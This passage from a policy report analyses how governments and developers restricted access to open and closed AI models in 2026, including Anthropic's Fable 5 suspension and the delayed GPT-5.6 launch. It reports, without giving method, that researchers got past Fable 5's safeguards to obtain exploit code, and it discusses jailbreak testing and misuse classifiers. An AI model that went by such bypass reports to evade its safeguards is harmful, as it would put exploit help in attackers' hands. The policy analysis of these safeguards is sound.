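| --- | --- | --- |
| Publication | New releases by developers the government can punish | Foreign developers, and everything already published |
| Hosting | Easy downloads, and rented use of the largest models | Foreign hosts, private copies and small models |
| Cloud compute | Some of the training of future models | Finished models, smuggled chips and better training methods |
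| Government purchasing | Use by agencies, and by contractors if the law covers them | Companies and people that sell nothing to the government |
| Company liability | Use by businesses with money to lose | Criminals, hobbyists and firms with no assets in the country |

The most direct restriction would be a rule on publication, which the United States has avoided. In January 2025 the Biden administration required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the rule did not control open-weight models. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 would also have fallen below the threshold, based on Kaplan's account of their training. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025.

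An export license makes little sense for an open model because the developer does not know who will download it. Just Security points out that developers would have to verify their users' identities, which would end open access, and that export controls do little about domestic misuse.

The cost of hardware helps the government most when it restricts hosting. In 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Under such an order, someone who wanted to use Kimi K3 would need a foreign host or very expensive machines. But a host could train a Chinese model a little further and rename it. To enforce the order, officials would need a way to prove where a set of weights came from and a rule for how much retraining makes a Chinese model American.

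The administration has also considered using the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that Americans may not supply without a license. SiliconANGLE reports that a listing would effectively have banned American companies from using a developer's models without a license. This seems too strong, since the list mainly governs what Americans send to a listed company, and someone who downloads a public file sends the company nothing. Commerce listed Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in January 2025, but Hugging Face was able to use its GLM-5.2 model a year and a half later. A listing might still deter companies with cautious lawyers.

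Financial sanctions, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called "on the table", would go further because they can forbid all dealings with a company. Sharma notes that Kimi K3's license requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. If sanctions made that agreement illegal, large American hosts could not lawfully offer the model. People who run it themselves or through a small host would not need the agreement.

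According to Sharma, every restriction that Congress has enacted limits what the government itself buys or uses. The defense bill of December 2025, for example, gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. Such rules are fairly easy to enforce and raise few free-speech problems, since the government is choosing its own tools.

On 30 July Senator Tom Cotton asked Lutnick to bar any company that does business with the US government from using Chinese open models. Congress did something similar in 2018, when it stopped agencies from contracting with companies that used Huawei equipment. Many large American companies have federal contracts, so Cotton's rule would come close to a ban for big business without restricting startups or individuals.

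Liability works best against companies that a court can fine. A commentary in Tech Policy Press agrees with the industry that a ban on open models is "a terrible idea" but objects to exempting them from rules on reducing risk. Under its proposal, developers of both open and closed models would have to address foreseeable dangers before release. The rule would apply at the last point when a developer can still act, but an American court would struggle to enforce it against a company in Beijing. If developers were also liable for whatever strangers did with altered copies, few American companies would publish a strong model.

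Kerr's point that online law works best against businesses applies here too. Rules on purchasing, hosting and liability could mostly stop American companies from relying on Chinese suppliers, but would do little to keep hacking tools from criminals. Some defenders who obeyed the rules would also lose a tool they use.

### American policy at the end of 2026

The Trump administration began by supporting open models. In August 2025 its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested that the government opposed export controls on them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). That month a group of senators wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, asking him to look for backdoors in Chinese open models. Their letter, from the Office of Senator Young (2025), cited the program to remove Huawei's equipment from American phone networks.

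By June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, 2026). In July, after Kimi K3, officials considered limits on government purchasing and public security warnings that would discourage companies from using Chinese models without forbidding it (*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI*, 2026). In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had still not listed any Chinese developer over distillation.

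Then, on 16 November, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips, closing a gap that had let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not buy. Overseas data centers serving companies in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries must now identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Sellers also need additional licenses to supply chips to five countries that the department considers likely smuggling routes, including Malaysia and Singapore. The rule may slow the training of future Chinese models, but it does not restrict those already published.

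Four days later, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that open-weight Chinese models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. It also found that the United States had no open-weight competitor at the price and performance customers wanted. Its first two recommendations are to build one and to find out which models are running where. The chairmen compared the situation to that of Huawei, whose cheap equipment had spread through rural phone networks before Congress paid to remove it.

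Sharma's account of that program shows why the comparison is imperfect. Congress set aside $1.9 billion, approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work was still unfinished after six years. Deleting a model and loading another costs a company far less than replacing a radio tower. But a model is harder for an inspector to find, because it may be one file among millions or part of a product whose buyers have never heard of the model.

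Going into December, American policy consisted mainly of purchasing rules, chip controls and threats. Private companies and individuals could still use Chinese open models. Congress and the administration had left the matter in roughly the same place in the summer.

### China's own choice

The Chinese government's decision may matter more than the US government's, since most of the leading open models are Chinese. Webster thinks it can certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means, so it must have found the releases so far acceptable.

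The Chinese government has had good reasons to allow open models. They put Chinese technology into products around the world, attract investors and talent, bring customers to Chinese cloud services, and undercut American companies' prices. American export controls also leave Chinese developers short of chips, so they struggle to serve many users while training the next model. Publishing the weights lets others supply the hardware. Even if November's compute rule leaves Chinese companies with less to publish, it could therefore give them another reason to release their weights.

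On 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. He also called for security and controllability in the same speech, although some observers took his support for open source as a promise. Nine days earlier, Reuters had reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on foreign access to their most advanced models. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that the options went as far as barring public release.

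Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will make Beijing close its models. Someone who used a model to organize against the Party would still have to reach people through platforms that check identities and monitor posts. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to lead Beijing to close them, but in August the best Chinese models were still much worse at hacking than the American ones.

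On 16 October, China's Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or paid connections. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models but might not be able to get their own copies of the newest ones. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws.

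The draft leaves a good deal of room for open models. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights became public while the proposal was pending. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, but is not doing so. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026) that China may be moving away from its long-standing support for open weights.

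Officials will find it hard to decide which models the controls should cover. A model that writes good software is usually also good at finding flaws in it, so they would have to decide how skilled a model must be before publishing it is too dangerous, and then measure that skill reliably. They also cannot easily let a model spread at home while keeping it from foreigners, because one person who downloads the weights in Shanghai can post them anywhere. For the most capable models, an export control would in practice ban publication, and Chinese companies and universities that build on those models would lose access to them too.

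## How access to the strongest closed models was restricted in 2026

Governments can restrict closed models much more easily than published ones. On 12 June 2026, a letter from the US government led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models worldwide. Most exclusions that year were short, and between April and July the public waited 13 to 63 days for the newest American models. But Anthropic also began releasing its strongest models in two versions, and in November it was still limiting the version that helps with hacking to people it had vetted.

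### Project Glasswing

Anthropic made the first of these decisions itself. On 7 April, under a program called Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It kept the model from everyone else because of the model's hacking ability. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, supported the restriction the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

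By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June the company added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It chose organizations whose failure would do the most harm, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to fill a limited number of places, but a small company could hardly qualify unless many others depended on its software.

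Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. About 200 organizations now had them, fewer than one in 500 of those Anthropic expected to need them.

### The executive order of 2 June

On the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed an executive order on government access to new models. An early draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release, while technology companies wanted 14 (Aletihad, 2026). The White House planned a signing ceremony for 21 May but postponed it over concerns about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The final version, which Trump signed privately, set the limit at 30 days.

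The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how well models can hack, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether its unreleased model is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
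4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early.

Under the order, the 30-day wait comes before release to the trusted partners, although news reports usually described it as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days even if everyone followed the order exactly.

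The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license for releasing a model. This assurance is limited, because another section preserves federal agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department used one of these, its power over exports, ten days later.

The companies welcomed the order. Altman said it "gets the balance right", and both Google and Anthropic called it an important step.

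### Fable 5 and the directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, with different safeguards. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers check each conversation for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation. When they detect one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

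The effect on some professions was much larger than that average. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to the older model because it could not yet reliably tell harmless ones from dangerous ones. As a result, a cancer researcher did most of their work with Opus 4.8, despite paying the same subscription price as a novelist who got nearly everything Fable 5 could do.

Officials had some reason to be nervous about the release. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model, but a week later it described its own as strong enough. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief test.

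At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, and it switched both models off for everyone. In the Yahoo case, by contrast, the French judge had accepted a filter that would miss some French visitors.

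Customers could still use Anthropic's other models. The guesthouse owner could keep answering emails with Opus 4.8 and might not have noticed much difference, but a programmer who had spent three days moving a large project to Fable 5 would have noticed.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later learned that researchers at Amazon, which hosts its models, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

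Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. It also reports that all eight of the other models tested, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If this is right, the directive kept very little from foreign attackers, who could have used Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, instead.

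The evidence comes from the company, which wanted its product restored, and the government published none of its own. Officials could also argue that a trick that works on an easy task may soon work on a hard one, and that they had to act before anyone knew whether it would. That argument would justify a suspension of a few days better than one of nearly three weeks.

### How the two models came back

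The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it approved a group of American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for the rest of its American and foreign Glasswing partners.

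Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also interrupted customers' harmless programming work more often.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, and supply computing power for government research. These promises were not entirely new, since Anthropic had cooperated with government testers for nearly two years. But the executive order had left early access up to each company, and Anthropic promised more of it only after losing its best product for 18 days. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result "a fragile truce".

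Price also limited who could use Fable 5. At launch, Anthropic planned to include it in paid plans for two weeks, then charge extra until it had enough computing capacity. The suspension took up most of those two weeks. When the model returned, subscribers could use it for up to half of their weekly limit until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits. At the business price of $50 per million output tokens, $20 buys 400,000 tokens, ignoring input charges. That is plenty for a guesthouse's emails, but an agent working on a large program could use that many in a day.

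### GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, which it had planned to release to everyone. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* records that Altman called the change of plan "bad news" and said the government had requested it. He had praised the executive order 24 days earlier.

Only a small group of organizations could use the model at first. Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI sent the government their names and the government gave feedback. These organizations used the model through OpenAI's paid API for developers or its programming tool, Codex. ChatGPT did not offer it during the preview, according to OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*.

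GPT‑5.6 Sol was not in the most dangerous class under OpenAI's own safety rules. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model found flaws in the Firefox and Chromium browsers but did not build a complete working attack on its own. The company still wanted a phased release with strong safeguards, but it was the government that wanted to begin with so few customers.

On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch of GPT-5.6. *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (Axios, 2026) gave the launch date as 9 July. The model came out that day in ChatGPT, Codex and the developer service (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push*), after the public had waited 13 days.

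The 13-day delay of GPT-5.6 gave people little time to repair software. If they fix half of the remaining flaws every four months, about 930 of 1,000 flaws are still open after 13 days. About 700 would still be open after 63 days, the time between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. The GPT-5.6 delay makes more sense as extra time for testing safeguards, and OpenAI planned two more weeks of testing by people. But the company could have done that testing before announcing the model, as developers usually do.

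### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary process, and a White House official told Semafor that they had finished on time. On 4 August the administration presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few others, but did not plan to publish it.

Outsiders know about the framework through people familiar with the meeting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but that neither term has a clear definition. The framework seems to leave out open-weight models. Some developers saw this as an advantage because they would face fewer obstacles. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models that the government had, in effect, approved.

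During a review, the developer's own employees would also have limited access to the model. A 30-day limit on internal use would slightly reduce the head start developers get from their unreleased models, which delaying public release cannot do.

On 9 September a group of organizations asked Trump to make the White House AI framework public. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected to a confidential process for giving the government priority access.

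The secrecy makes the record after July hard to complete. A developer could give the government a finished model 30 days before announcing it, and customers would see an ordinary launch. The lack of another public dispute like the one over Fable 5 therefore does not show that the government stopped delaying models.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the audits would be independent, that the companies would guard against models getting into systems without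 permission, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

These commitments concern how companies control their own models but do not determine who may use them. The Accord is also voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves". Reuters reported the first deadlines on 3 December. The companies must set up safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of that month, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

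The Accord could still affect access indirectly. If auditors gave the government trustworthy evidence about a model's safeguards, officials would have less reason to hold back its release when the safeguards worked and better grounds for holding it back when they failed.

### From Glasswing to permanent tiers

Glasswing began as an emergency measure, but by autumn Anthropic had turned it into a standing program. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models, with fewer blocked requests than the public gets. Existing Glasswing members moved into a level called Specialized Access. Anthropic had also planned a separate program for biologists, who would get Fable 5 with the blocks on biology and chemistry removed but the blocks on hacking kept. OpenAI runs a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, through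 which it offered GPT-5.5 to security researchers.

Trusted access replaces a single decision about whether a model is safe to release with many decisions about who may use which parts of it. This helps a hospital's security team, which can now apply instead of hoping for an invitation, but it requires the developer to know much more about its customers. Anthropic also keeps traffic on these models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, to look for attacks. People therefore cannot use the best model without the developer storing their conversations.

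The unofficial guide *How to Use Claude Mythos*, from mythos.one, reports that only American organizations could get Mythos 5.1 in September. If that is accurate, some of the foreign partners that received Mythos Preview in June could not get its successor.

Anthropic again released two versions in November, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anyone can use Fable 5.2. The October program promised its members new models as they came out, so they should get Mythos 5.2.

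On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay in training.

Customers lost no access when the pause began, because Fable 5.2 stayed available. The pause applies only to general release, so Anthropic could still give a new model to vetted users, and the gap between their access and the public's could grow for as long as the pause lasts. The 14-day wait reduces the company's own head start, but only slightly if the public has to wait for months.

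### Short delays and lasting tiers

The table lists the main restrictions of 2026. Each restriction's length runs from the day people lost access to a model, or first learned of one they could not use, to the day they could use it or an equivalent.

| What people could not use | Who decided | Who went without | Dates in 2026 | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Everyone outside Glasswing | 7 April to 9 June, when Fable 5 came out | 63 days |
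| Fable 5 | Commerce Department barred foreigners; Anthropic suspended everyone | Everyone | 12 June to 1 July | 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | Commerce Department and Anthropic, as above | Glasswing partners | From 12 June | At least 14 days for the first American partners, at least 18 for the rest |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Everyone except cleared customers | 26 June to 9 July | 13 days |
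| Mythos models' help with hacking | Anthropic | Everyone it has not vetted | Since 7 April | Eight months so far |
| New Anthropic frontier models | Anthropic | The general public | Since 30 November | Until its filters improve |

The public could use a Mythos-class model for about three of the 85 days between 7 April and 1 July. From then until Anthropic's pause, waits for whole models were either short or no longer publicly visible.

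The restriction on hacking help, by contrast, has lasted through three generations of Anthropic's models, and the company has set up an application process for exemptions. The trend is therefore toward lasting tiers of access, with short delays added when a new model worries the government or its developer. A tier matters less than a delay to most people, who never ask for what it blocks, but it matters more to a security researcher at a small firm because the restriction has no end date.

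The tiers may not last as long as the companies intend. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones in hacking by about four to seven months, and anyone can download them without applying for access. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Once a comparable model is free to download, blocking the same help in Fable would mostly inconvenience honest customers. Anthropic would then have a good reason to keep only the blocks on abilities that open models still lack.

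### Who lost access

The public lost access to the newest models for weeks at a time but could always use the previous ones. The restrictions put people at most a few months behind the frontier, about where those who rely on open-weight models always are.

The June directive named only foreigners, but Americans lost Fable 5 for just as long because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. Foreign partners did wait longer for Mythos 5, because the first approvals went only to American organizations. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the directive, advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. A company with such controls could obey a future directive by cutting off only foreigners. That order would be easier for the government to give, since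 no American voter would lose access.

Small firms lost out mainly because of how the first users were chosen, although no rule excluded them. Anthropic looked for organizations that millions of people depend on, and OpenAI began with a short list of partners known to the government. For 63 days, a startup selling a security product had to compete without Mythos Preview against large companies that had it. The executive order asked officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models, but only "where appropriate". Maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, could apply through a separate Anthropic program.

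Companies that did not attend the August meeting could not know whether their models were covered or what a review would require. This was a problem for small AI developers in particular, because a large developer can send a lawyer to Washington to find out.

### Whether the government acted legitimately

In his letter, Lutnick justified the June directive by citing the need to protect technologies "essential to the national security of the United States". Critics object mainly to how the administration used its power, and few deny that a model able to break into computers is a proper concern for a government.

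Anthropic was in an awkward position, because Amodei had just asked for a law that would let the government block dangerous models. The company said it still supported such a power, provided that Congress created it and officials used it openly, fairly and on technical grounds. It argued that the directive met none of these conditions, and warned that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything, since every safeguard in the industry has some weakness. This warning is the company's best argument, because a workable rule has to separate minor jailbreaks from serious ones, and in June nobody had agreed on how to do that. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

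OpenAI accepted the restriction on its model but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, defenders and foreign partners. The company had a commercial interest in selling its model sooner. It also had little freedom to refuse, because the government had taken a competitor's model off the market two weeks earlier.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described the result as an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it "a backdoor licensing regime". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute expected the framework to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argued that the president could secretly give one party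 early access before an election and deny it to the other.

The accusation of licensing fits what happened in June and July very well. Under a licensing system, a company needs the state's permission before it can sell, and OpenAI sent the government a list of customers, waited for approval and then launched. The process lacked the published criteria and right of appeal that a formal license would have come with. The evidence is weaker for later months, because the framework is secret and nobody outside knows whether the government has refused anyone.

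Some critics suspected that the government restricted Anthropic's models because of a grudge. The company and the Defense Department had fought since February over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic had sued. The government then imposed export controls on Anthropic, citing a weakness that the company says other models shared. But officials lifted those controls in less than three weeks, and they also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Alarm about hacking explains both cases, whereas a grudge against Anthropic doesn't explain the request to OpenAI. A grudge may still help explain why Anthropic got a legal order instead of a request.

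*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, focuses more on the longer term. It warns that the directive showed America's allies they could lose access to a frontier model overnight. European governments have already announced plans to build more of their own technology, and a group of British companies including BAE Systems wants to develop a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Countries that cannot afford this may turn to open-weight models instead, as Singapore did when it built its national program on Alibaba's Qwen. A restriction meant to protect an American advantage could therefore send customers to China. Their access would not be fully secure there either, since China proposed its own export controls in October.

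RUSI also warns of capture, meaning that the government could come to shape what AI companies sell and to whom. Without a common standard for access, each company has to negotiate alone. A company that depends on government contracts, or has just lost its best product, can't easily say no. Giving the government early access may also become a commercial advantage, because an official partner is more likely to win public contracts. Companies would then have a reason to accept controls that their customers dislike.

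As an alternative, RUSI points to the European Union's AI Act, which lets regulators demand information about general-purpose models and test them. Companies can read those rules in advance, while the American threshold is classified. But developers are reluctant to show a regulator more than they must, and the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" for outside testers without defining it.

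The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models if the government discloses them and companies can challenge them in court. It accepts that another administration might have acted against Mythos in the same way. Had these conditions applied in June, Anthropic would have known exactly what the government thought was wrong with Fable 5, and a judge could have asked why only Fable 5 had to be recalled when eight other models had the same weakness.
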